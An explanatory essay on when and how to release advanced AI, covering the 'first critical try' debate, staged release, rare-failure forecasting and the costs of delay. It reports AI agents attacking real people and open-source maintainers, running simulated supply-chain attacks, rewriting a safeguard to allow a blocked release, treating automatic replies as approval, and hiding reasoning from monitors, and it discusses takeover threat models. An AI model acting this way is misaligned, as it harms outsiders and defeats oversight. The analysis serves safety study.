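| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a longer period, without coordinating | Better than in the short-term case, because people have time to correct each agent |

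Avoiding a takeover by one AI agent can conflict with avoiding a takeover by several. The obvious defence against a superhuman AI hacker is a superhuman AI that works in cybersecurity, and the obvious way to supervise an AI whose work nobody understands is with another AI. The more people rely on such arrangements, the more power AI agents hold collectively. Some defences avoid this problem, such as tools that are not agents and technology whose behaviour people can verify. Carlsmith nonetheless thinks that if development continues unabated, some group of agents will probably be able to take over by acting together.

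Agents might also seek power at around the same time without agreeing to. A war or natural disaster could make it easier for all of them at once, or one agent's open rebellion could encourage others to join. The timing matters because if a second agent escapes its developer's control six months after the first, people may have already dealt with the first, but they probably won't have if the gap is only a few days.

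A commenter on Carlsmith's analysis thought it left out cases in which people lose control before any AI has such an advantage. The commenter would call a try critical if people are unlikely to stop the process once it starts, because they can't or won't. People might be unwilling to stop a flawed system that the economy had come to depend on, which would be an extreme form of the operational pressure behind the accidents in the previous section.

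### How much earlier failures teach

Critics often answer Yudkowsky by saying that developers can learn from failures that don't kill everyone. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment beforehand, which Christiano rejects. Sam Marks, another safety researcher, wrote at the time that Yudkowsky's framing played down the importance of trial and error.

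Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the question was always whether people would learn enough. One of them compared it to asking whether an artist will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, which isn't answered by saying that selling paintings brings in money. The defence is fair to a point, since Yudkowsky does say in the 2022 list that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. But he is so pessimistic there about its value that Marks's complaint about the list's emphasis also seems fair.

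A simple calculation shows why both sides can be right. If a powerful system could fail disastrously in 20 independent ways, each with a 10% chance, then without any earlier experience the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. If 15 of these problems also appeared in weaker systems, and developers found and fixed them there, the risk would fall to 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%, which is much lower but still too high. If 19 appeared early and developers fixed them, the risk would fall to 10%. The dispute is largely about how many problems will appear early, and nobody has a good estimate.

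Marks accepted this way of putting it when he restated his view under *Irretrievability*. He thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that preparation with weaker systems can reduce it substantially. This preparation includes doing alignment research on those systems, strengthening defences in the outside world, and getting the weaker systems to do useful safety research. How much it helps depends on how long developers have, how seriously they take the work, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. He thinks Yudkowsky has never properly addressed the best reasons to expect such preparation to work, including in the 2026 post.

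Some of the replies concern which differences in conditions matter. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, has pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because the differences in conditions don't affect it. On the other side, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that if someone fears a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, testing a bomb a tenth of the size, and then one a fifth of the size, would not make the full-sized bomb any safer. Earlier steps reduce the risk of later ones only if the danger can be detected in advance.

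AI seems to have both problems that show up early and problems that may stay hidden. Developers will probably discover a model's tendency to delete files without asking while the model is weak, but they may miss its plan to seize power only when it is sure of succeeding. Some researchers doubt that a model could conceal such a plan for long, because systems that make mistakes at everything else should also make mistakes at hiding. They expect failures of growing severity, which would give developers many chances to notice the problem.

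The pessimists' best answer is that a company can notice a problem without solving it. It might train its model until the bad behaviour was rare enough for the product to sell, then build a stronger model and do the same again. The failures left at each stage would be the hardest to detect. NASA's repeated fixes to the space shuttle's seals followed a similar pattern.

There may also be more than one critical attempt. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to build their own successors over several generations, each of which would have to turn out well. If each attempt independently had a one in three chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be 5/9, or about 56%. If the number of attempts were unlimited, the risk per attempt would have to fall quickly to leave a lasting chance of survival. If the chances of failure were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving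 ten attempts would be 1/11, and it would keep falling towards zero. If they were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there would be about an even chance of surviving forever. Marks and Kokotajlo both expect the number of attempts to be limited, because at some point AI systems should become able to align their successors reliably.

### Whether safeguards make the failure worse

If people learn from small failures, a safeguard that prevents small failures might do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more radical version of this argument in *AI Safety*. They present it as a puzzle in which plausible assumptions lead to an implausible conclusion, but they find it surprisingly hard to refute.

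They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so that she may die instead of breaking a few bones. In these circumstances, giving her the chalk would be wrong. The argument about AI has the same form:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. The authors define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
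2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse things are expected to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The conclusion that people should not provide the safety measures depends mostly on the claim that failure is certain and on the decision to judge everything by the first failure.

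Suppose that AI's capacity for harm doubles every year, and that a failure would kill 80,000 people in year three and 640,000 in year six. A safeguard that only delayed the failure from year three to year six would make it eight times as bad. If the safeguard might instead prevent the failure altogether, it would reduce expected deaths only if its chance of doing so were greater than seven in eight, since one-eighth of 640,000 is 80,000. The argument against the safeguard can therefore hold even if there is a little doubt that failure is certain, especially when harm grows quickly, but it fails if the safeguard is likely enough to work.

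Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can be this good for long, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect safety takes far more precision than doing damage. Even if protections kept pace with AI's power on average, they would sometimes fall behind, and lapses would do more damage as that power grew. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually if AI's power grows without limit, but they are weaker if the dangerous period is limited, as Marks and Kokotajlo expect.

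Judging by the first failure is harder to defend. In the example, suppose that without the safeguard there would be a failure every year from year three to year six. Deaths would total 80,000 + 160,000 + 320,000 + 640,000, or 1.2 million, compared with 640,000 if the safeguard prevented all but the last failure. The argument works only if an early failure makes people stop, slow down or change course. Cappelen and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that an early disaster might prompt protections against a larger one. This is hard to reconcile with their doubts, elsewhere in the paper, about how much people would learn from failures.

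Some safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails, but others do not. A misuse classifier can have this effect by making a company comfortable releasing a stronger model, whereas a pause in training keeps the model at its current level of capability. The argument therefore applies to safeguards that developers treat as permission to go faster, and has little force against delay or restraint.

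The authors also concede that if there is a maximum level of harm, their argument applies only until a failure could reach it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a system that could kill everyone is already at that level, so a safeguard on the first critical try could not make failure any worse. (Cappelen and colleagues think that AI might do something worse than kill everyone, such as torturing people indefinitely.)

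### What follows for a release

On the one-attempt view, how well previous models behaved matters less than what the new model could do if its goals turned out to be bad. If it could not seize power, block its own correction or help a successor do either, the release is not critical, though there may be other reasons to delay it. If it could do any of these things, a good record with weaker models is only limited reassurance, even apart from the statistical limits of testing.

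Carlsmith expects the case for releasing many near-term systems to depend on what they can't do. A company might argue, for example, that its model could not escape its servers even if it tried. If a mistake about this would lead to disaster, the release is a critical try with respect to that claim. Such a claim is easier to test than one about the model's motives, provided the model isn't hiding its abilities.

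Kokotajlo suggests two ways to make a future critical try safer. Developers can make it less of a first attempt by running large, realistic tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, and less critical by adding overlapping safeguards and monitoring that would contain a failure. The Viking 1 case also suggests keeping the means of correcting a system out of that system's reach. For instance, an agent with permission to edit its own monitoring software could disable the monitoring by accident as well as on purpose.

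These precautions may be needed well before a public launch. Kokotajlo's main example of a critical try is an AI that runs a company's research and could use that position to pass its own goals on to its successor. That AI would be deployed internally, so a company that saved its strictest checks for the public launch would run them too late.

The value of a check also depends on how a company responds to the results. One commenter hoped that better tools for examining the inside of a model would catch dangerous plans in time, turning a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another replied that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that a competitor would overtake it.

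Yudkowsky thinks that engineers with good judgement would refuse to build superintelligence with current methods, so he doesn't recommend a more careful release. In his view, good engineers succeed partly by refusing projects they don't know how to do. An aerospace engineer asked for a contagious virus that safely stops people from ageing would say no, because the procedures that help a space probe reach Mars are useless without a sound design to start from. People who accept that there is a first critical try but, like Christiano and Marks, are more hopeful about learning beforehand don't have to draw the same conclusion.

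A developer cannot know in advance which release will be the critical one. An AI's chance of taking over would probably rise from one model to the next, with no obvious point at which it became high enough to matter. That chance would also depend on things outside the developer's control, such as how well other organisations had secured their computers or whether a war had broken out. If the danger came from several AI agents acting together, each company might release a model that was harmless on its own. Even after a release had gone well, the developer could not tell whether the model had been unable to take over or had been able to but had not tried.

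## The view that gradual release keeps failures small enough to learn from

Supporters of gradual release agree that developers cannot predict everything a new system will do. They argue that developers should therefore put systems into use early, while mistakes still do little harm. The best-known advocate is OpenAI, which calls the approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses its experience with each to make the next safer.

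### From GPT-2 to GPT-6

OpenAI first released a model in stages with GPT-2, which continued whatever text a user gave it. The company announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It first released a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

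Between steps, OpenAI looked for misuse and shared the model with outside researchers. In November it reported finding no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version half its size, so the last step seemed to add little risk from more convincing text. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector missed about one in 20 of the model's texts.

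OpenAI published open weights at every step, so it could not have reversed a release. Its only protection was the time between steps, which outsiders could shorten by reproducing a model before OpenAI released it. In August 2019, two computer science graduates released their own reconstruction of the full model.

From 2020, OpenAI kept its main models on its own servers, where it could see how people used them. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had worried most about political disinformation, but that the misuse it detected included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. This is good evidence for gradual release, because a company that had not released its model would have gone on preparing for the wrong problem.

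OpenAI set out the doctrine in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" and argued that gradual change gives governments and the public time to adapt. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI reconsidered its caution over GPT-2. At the time of GPT-2, it had expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, which developers could practise for only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. By 2025 it expected continuous progress, in which each system is similar enough to the next to teach developers something about it. Much of the doctrine depends on that expectation, and people who believe there will be a first critical try dispute it.

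By September 2026, the first stage of release took place inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal deployment before most staff could use the model as a coding agent. This experience shaped the safeguards for the public launch, including a monitoring system modelled on the internal one. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised the model to a limited set of organisations that day and to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. It planned to loosen restrictions on cybersecurity work some weeks later.

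### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to selected organisations, to give defenders time to repair them before attackers had a comparable tool. That month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested it on a simulated attack on a small company network, and it was the first model to complete the attack.

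The head start was short, since AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only a few weeks after its evaluation of Mythos Preview. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed the network attack in two of ten attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that by December, two newer OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run. One company's restriction protects defenders only until a competitor catches up, though even a few weeks may be enough to repair the worst flaws.

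Restricting who can use a model also doesn't control whom the model can affect. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models. It found that in ten runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet without authorisation. A later Anthropic model, Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst, the agent tried to slip harmful code into an open-source project and invented online identities to urge the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, but was not a user of the model, so choosing different early users would not have protected them.

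### How a canary release works

Most large online services release updates gradually as a matter of routine. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. It usually has four steps:

1. The team freezes the new version and tests it on cases that it did not use during development.
2. It chooses what to measure and what results would be unacceptable. For an AI agent, the measures might include errors, response times, complaints and attempts to exceed scope.
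3. It sends a small share of traffic, perhaps 1%, to the new version and compares the results with those of the old one over the same period.
4. If any result is unacceptable, it stops and performs a rollback. Otherwise, it raises the share to perhaps 5%, then 25%, then 100%, and checks the results each time.

The second step has to come before the third, because a team that sees the results first can usually find a reason to call them acceptable.

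*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) adapts this method to agents that propose changes to themselves. A change must improve something by a meaningful amount without making any protected ability worse by more than a fixed margin. It must also pass every mandatory check, such as a limit on permissions, however well it performs otherwise. Lonkar compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version, because comparing each update with the previous one would allow a slow decline. Ten updates that each lost 1% would pass one by one but together lose almost 10%. The framework is theoretical, and Lonkar has not tried it on a real agent.

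A canary release reduces the number of failures that occur before a company notices a problem. Suppose a new version fails in one task in 10,000, the service handles 100 million tasks a day, and the company takes a day to notice. A full release would cause 10,000 failures before the rollback, while a 1% release would cause 100 and teach the company the same lesson.

The first failure would still happen, however, and be just as bad. Gradual release limits how many more failures occur before somebody stops the system. This is very useful if each failure does a little damage, but it doesn't help if the first one is a catastrophe.

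### Error budgets

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) explains a rule that Google's engineers developed for deciding how much failure to accept while releasing new versions. The engineers set a target for a service, such as working 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The team may keep releasing new features until outages use up the budget, and then it works on stability instead.

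The rule settles in advance an argument that developers and operators would otherwise have before every launch. Under it, excessive caution also counts as a mistake, since a team that never uses up its budget could probably have moved faster.

An error budget works because outages are temporary and roughly interchangeable. A user who can't reach her email for ten minutes reads it later, and next month the team has another 43 minutes of allowed downtime. *Site Reliability Engineering* makes an exception for products such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

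The argument for gradual release does not hold for irreversible harm. A new month does not undo a death or a leak of medical records, and if the first critical try fails, there may be no next month. A success rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. An agent that handles 99.9% of a million tasks safely still fails 1,000 times, and those failures could be badly formatted spreadsheets or deleted patient files.

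Safety engineers set numerical limits on deadly failures. Under US aviation guidance, for example, a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Designers must stay under this limit, but airlines may not treat any remaining margin as permission to risk crashes while trying out new features.

### A protective update that skipped the stages

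Gradual release is hardest to justify for protective software, because customers stay exposed to new threats until they receive the update. The security company CrowdStrike makes a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack. In 2024, customers could choose to run slightly older versions of the program. But CrowdStrike sent all customers the data files used to detect attacks at the same time, so that it could respond quickly to new threats.

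On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed the Windows computers that received it. CrowdStrike explained that the file relied on 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. When the program looked for the last one, it read from an invalid part of memory. The company's tests had accepted any value for the 21st input, so they never exposed the mismatch, and a faulty checking tool then approved the file.

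CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing the file did not repair these computers, because many crashed again on startup before they could download a correction. Like Viking 1, they could not receive a fix remotely, but technicians could reach them in person and delete the file by hand.

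If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed. The fault appeared at once, so even a short wait would have exposed it. The company's case for speed was reasonable for any single update, since most were harmless and some stopped attacks, but that speed also let one bad file reach everyone before anybody could react. CrowdStrike later began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when to receive them.

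### What a clean trial proves

Almost any trial would have exposed CrowdStrike's fault, but a rare fault can go undetected even in a long trial. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of failing seriously on each task, independently of the others. Its chance of completing *n* tasks without a serious failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

To see how high the failure rate could be after a clean trial, statisticians commonly ask which rate would produce such a trial only 5% of the time:

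(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a hypothetical trial of 54,000 tasks produced no serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/54,000, or 1 in 18,000. If the model then handled 100 million tasks a day, the company could not rule out about 5,600 serious failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the trial is too small to show it.

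A canary release that ran for a week at 1% of that traffic without a failure would cover 7 million tasks and lower the bound to about 43 failures a day. To lower it to one a day, the company would need 300 million tasks without a failure, which is three days of full use, so only the full release is large enough to test for sufficiently rare failures.

Real trials usually prove less than this. The calculation assumes that someone notices every failure. If the company's monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles. The calculation also assumes that the trial resembles later use. If the 54,000 tasks were 540 tasks repeated 100 times each, they might provide little more evidence than 540 tasks would.

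### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some researchers try to estimate the frequency of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows a particular behaviour, and finds that many queries had small but non-zero probabilities.

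Much of the risk in a deployment comes from the few queries most likely to get a harmful answer. The researchers therefore measured how the highest probability of a harmful answer rises with the number of queries, and extended the trend to numbers they could not test. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 gets a harmful answer one time in a million, the riskiest in 1,000 one time in 100,000, and the riskiest in 10,000 one time in 10,000. If the trend continued, the riskiest in a million would get a harmful answer one time in 100. A tester who asked each of the 10,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

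Anthropic concluded that, with enough attempts to get round a model's safeguards, one will probably succeed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for a similar problem, the chance that at least one query in a set has a risk above a chosen limit. If one query in 10,000 is that risky, the chance that a set of 10,000 queries includes at least one is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63%.

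These forecasts depend on the trend continuing beyond the data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) presents predictability as something developers can train for, by fine-tuning a model so that forecasts of its rare failures become more accurate. But all such methods require researchers to name the behaviour in advance, so they cannot forecast a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

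### Replaying real conversations

A different method tests the new model on real conversations before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and removed identifying details. They deleted the old model's last answer in each conversation and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team used these counts as forecasts and compared them with what happened after the release.

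When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses especially difficult prompts, covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. Within those categories, the usual test was right 54% of the time and the simulation 92%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the typical error in the predicted rates at a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for actual use, whereas it recognised traditional tests almost every time.

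For GPT-5.4, the method did about as well overall as a forecast that each misbehaviour would stay as common as before, because little had changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most errors of this size to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which better engineering could reduce.

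OpenAI does not expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, such a failure could still occur up to 500 times daily. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get the private conversations the method relies on. When the company used a public collection of chats instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

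### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much results can depend on test design. OpenAI found Astra much better at staying within scope than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found that Astra exceeded its scope more often.

| Test | Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypot | A very hard hacking exercise, with a forbidden shortcut planted nearby | Took the shortcut in 48% of runs | 0% |
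| OpenAI's simulated deployment | 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff | 73 serious flags | 34 serious flags |
| AISI's simulation | A hard hacking exercise after many failed attempts, with the internet apparently within reach | Full unauthorised attack in 6.3% of runs | 29.2% |

In the honeypot test, an agent had to break into an authorised target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI chose problems that were extremely difficult or impossible, and hid a second piece of text in the surrounding test equipment, where it was easier to reach but off limits. The company built the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It says it did not train Astra on similar traps, so the result suggests that Astra's general training against cheating carried over to an unfamiliar case. But OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services and can't show that Astra would respect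 every boundary.

The AISI test instead tempted the agent to go outside the networks it was allowed to use. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. Most began with a summary of earlier failures, one of which listed about 20 approaches that had failed over more than 19 hours. The instructions named the networks within scope, which did not include the internet, but the agent seemed able to reach it. Other models played the websites and people it met there, so nothing it did affected the real world.

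After more failures, Astra often noticed that its target seemed to use an open-source component and decided to corrupt that component. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it depends on. Astra created fake accounts and sometimes submitted useful code first to win the maintainer's trust. The percentages in the table come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) and count only runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code. GPT-5.5 never tried to. Many runs ended while the agent was still trying to open an account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

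Both hacking tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so safeguards can't explain why the two models' ranking reversed between the tests. A more likely explanation is that the tests measured different behaviors. Astra had become more likely to leave the test equipment alone, but also more likely to target outsiders when nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had attacked most often and added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This safety measure is unusually easy to apply, but an agent that still attacks outsiders in 8% of such runs should not be left unsupervised.

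Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs in these ten scenarios. No human was present, so it received an automatic reply telling it to continue and use its best judgement. Developers commonly use such replies for operational reliability, to keep agents working without interruption, but in 44% of runs Astra treated the reply as approval to attack.

The main doubt about AISI's result is whether Astra would do the same outside a simulation. It often mentioned that its surroundings might be fake, sometimes to justify attacking, and Souly and colleagues don't know how much this suspicion contributed to the attacks. But a model's suspicion is a poor safeguard because it can be wrong, and an agent that harms people whenever it believes they are imaginary will eventually harm real ones. Astra once declared a 64-character code fake after miscounting it as 63. During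 AISI's real incident in July, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

OpenAI's simulated deployment tested how the model behaves in ordinary work. The company replayed its staff's coding tasks and counted actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. If the two models were equally prone to such actions, a split as uneven as 34 to 73 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so the improvement is probably real. One flagged case resembles what Rasmussen described. A user asked for urgent changes, a safeguard blocked their release from an unreviewed branch of the code, and Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception.

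Part of the fall may have come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. The monitor judged each action partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's other tests found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The improvement remained when those tasks were excluded, but this check can't exclude tasks where the model suspected a test without writing it down.

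The run also produced 34 flags in 54,218 tasks. At 100 million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 63,000 flags a day, although OpenAI cautions that its staff's tasks differ from those of its customers. None of the flags were at the highest level of severity, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of such actions could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000.

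The results are compatible if Astra behaves better in most work and worse in a rare kind of situation. Average behaviour matters more to most users, but the maintainer of an open-source project gets no benefit when the agent behaves well, so the rare situation matters most to them. Souly and colleagues conclude that developers increasingly need defences that don't depend on the model's good behaviour, such as isolation and monitoring.

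### Failures that appear only at full scale

Some failures depend on how many people or agents use a system, so even a well-run early stage will miss them. The first users are often selected organisations with little reason to attack the model. A general release also brings in people who will try thousands of prompts and share the ones that work. Even a few repeated attempts can succeed. When the security company Gray Swan tried to hijack Astra with instructions hidden in outside material, it estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. This was much lower than Sol's 27%, but a determined attacker could make far more than 15 attempts.

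Agents can also affect each other, and a trial with 1% of the agents includes only about 0.01% of the possible pairs. For example, 100 agents form 4,950 pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI started testing whether its agents look for other agents and follow their instructions. Astra did this less than Sol. But the tests did not cover communication between agents working for the same user, even though OpenAI's staff had already noticed such communication in internal testing.

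The harm from each failure can also grow with the number of failures. A technician can repair one crashed computer in a few minutes. When CrowdStrike's file crashed millions at once, there were not enough technicians, and an airline could not borrow working machines from a neighbour with the same problem. A 1% trial would have revealed the fault in the file, but it could not have shown how long airports would take to recover if everyone's computers failed on the same morning.

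## The view that waiting has costs of its own

A gradual release can take weeks, and a pause to solve a hard safety problem could take years. Critics of delay point out that people keep dying of diseases that AI might help cure, and that competitors may not wait. Some of these critics want to go as fast as possible and others favor some slowing down, but they agree that holding a system back is not automatically the safe choice.

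### What people lose while they wait

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down, but he also gives a personal account of the harm delay can do. In his September essay, he writes that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure, and that he himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay to that work would lead to a great many preventable deaths.

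In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei adds that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to judge the trade-off. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get American or European approval. He worries more about slow regulators than about missed risks for medicines that AI helps discover, but he wants authorities to be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe AI model.

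How much people lose also depends on what they can use in the meantime. When a company holds back a new model for a month, its customers usually keep the old one, so they lose only a month of the improvement. That loss is small if the new model writes slightly better emails, but much larger if it can do something valuable that no earlier model could.

The harm from waiting is clearest in security work. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best defenses against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. If attackers already have a capable model, withholding a better one from a hospital's security staff leaves the hospital exposed for longer. But this mainly supports giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, because a general release would give attackers the same tool at the same time.

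### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew wide attention to the dangers of advanced AI, has made a detailed case against long delays. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette. A patient may reasonably accept a substantial chance of dying in surgery if the disease will kill him anyway. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

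Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

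In practice, developers could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls by a fixed fraction each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *r*. People die at a rate *m*<sub>0</sub> of 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The delay that maximises life expectancy is then

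*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows the best delay in years for several cases.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

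With an initial risk of 50%, waiting is pointless if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it very quickly. The best wait is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. The formula also implies launching while the risk is still fairly high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. Waiting another year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but the expected number of lives saved would be roughly offset by the deaths that year of people who would have survived the launch.

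Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest just after developers had built the system, when they could test it directly and use it to help with the research. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. He therefore advises moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before full deployment, often for a few months or years. He would also let test results decide the length of the pause. The tests in his model are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each one 80% of the time, but they still improve the decision.

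This advice requires developers to study a dangerous system without losing control of it, and the pause would start too late if the first critical try came during internal deployment.

The results also depend on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive now. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive. He acknowledges that even very long delays could then be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely, as he argued in 2003.

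A second assumption in the model is that everyone faces the same constant risk of death, whatever their age. This makes delay look worse than it is, even for people alive now, because 2.5% of people die each year in the model. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay more than threefold, and a realistic death rate would make the best delay longer.

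Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom's paper, disagrees. He worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls speeding up AI under present circumstances "abhorrent".

Bostrom does not derive a policy from his figures, partly because a real pause could go wrong in ways that his formula leaves out. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one that would help. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly afterwards. A temporary ban might become permanent. Work might also continue among less careful developers or in secret military programmes.

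### Rivals who do not wait

The worry that a rival would pull ahead dominates the political debate. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told CBS News in September 2026 that China would "race ahead" if the United States paused all development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Trump also rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

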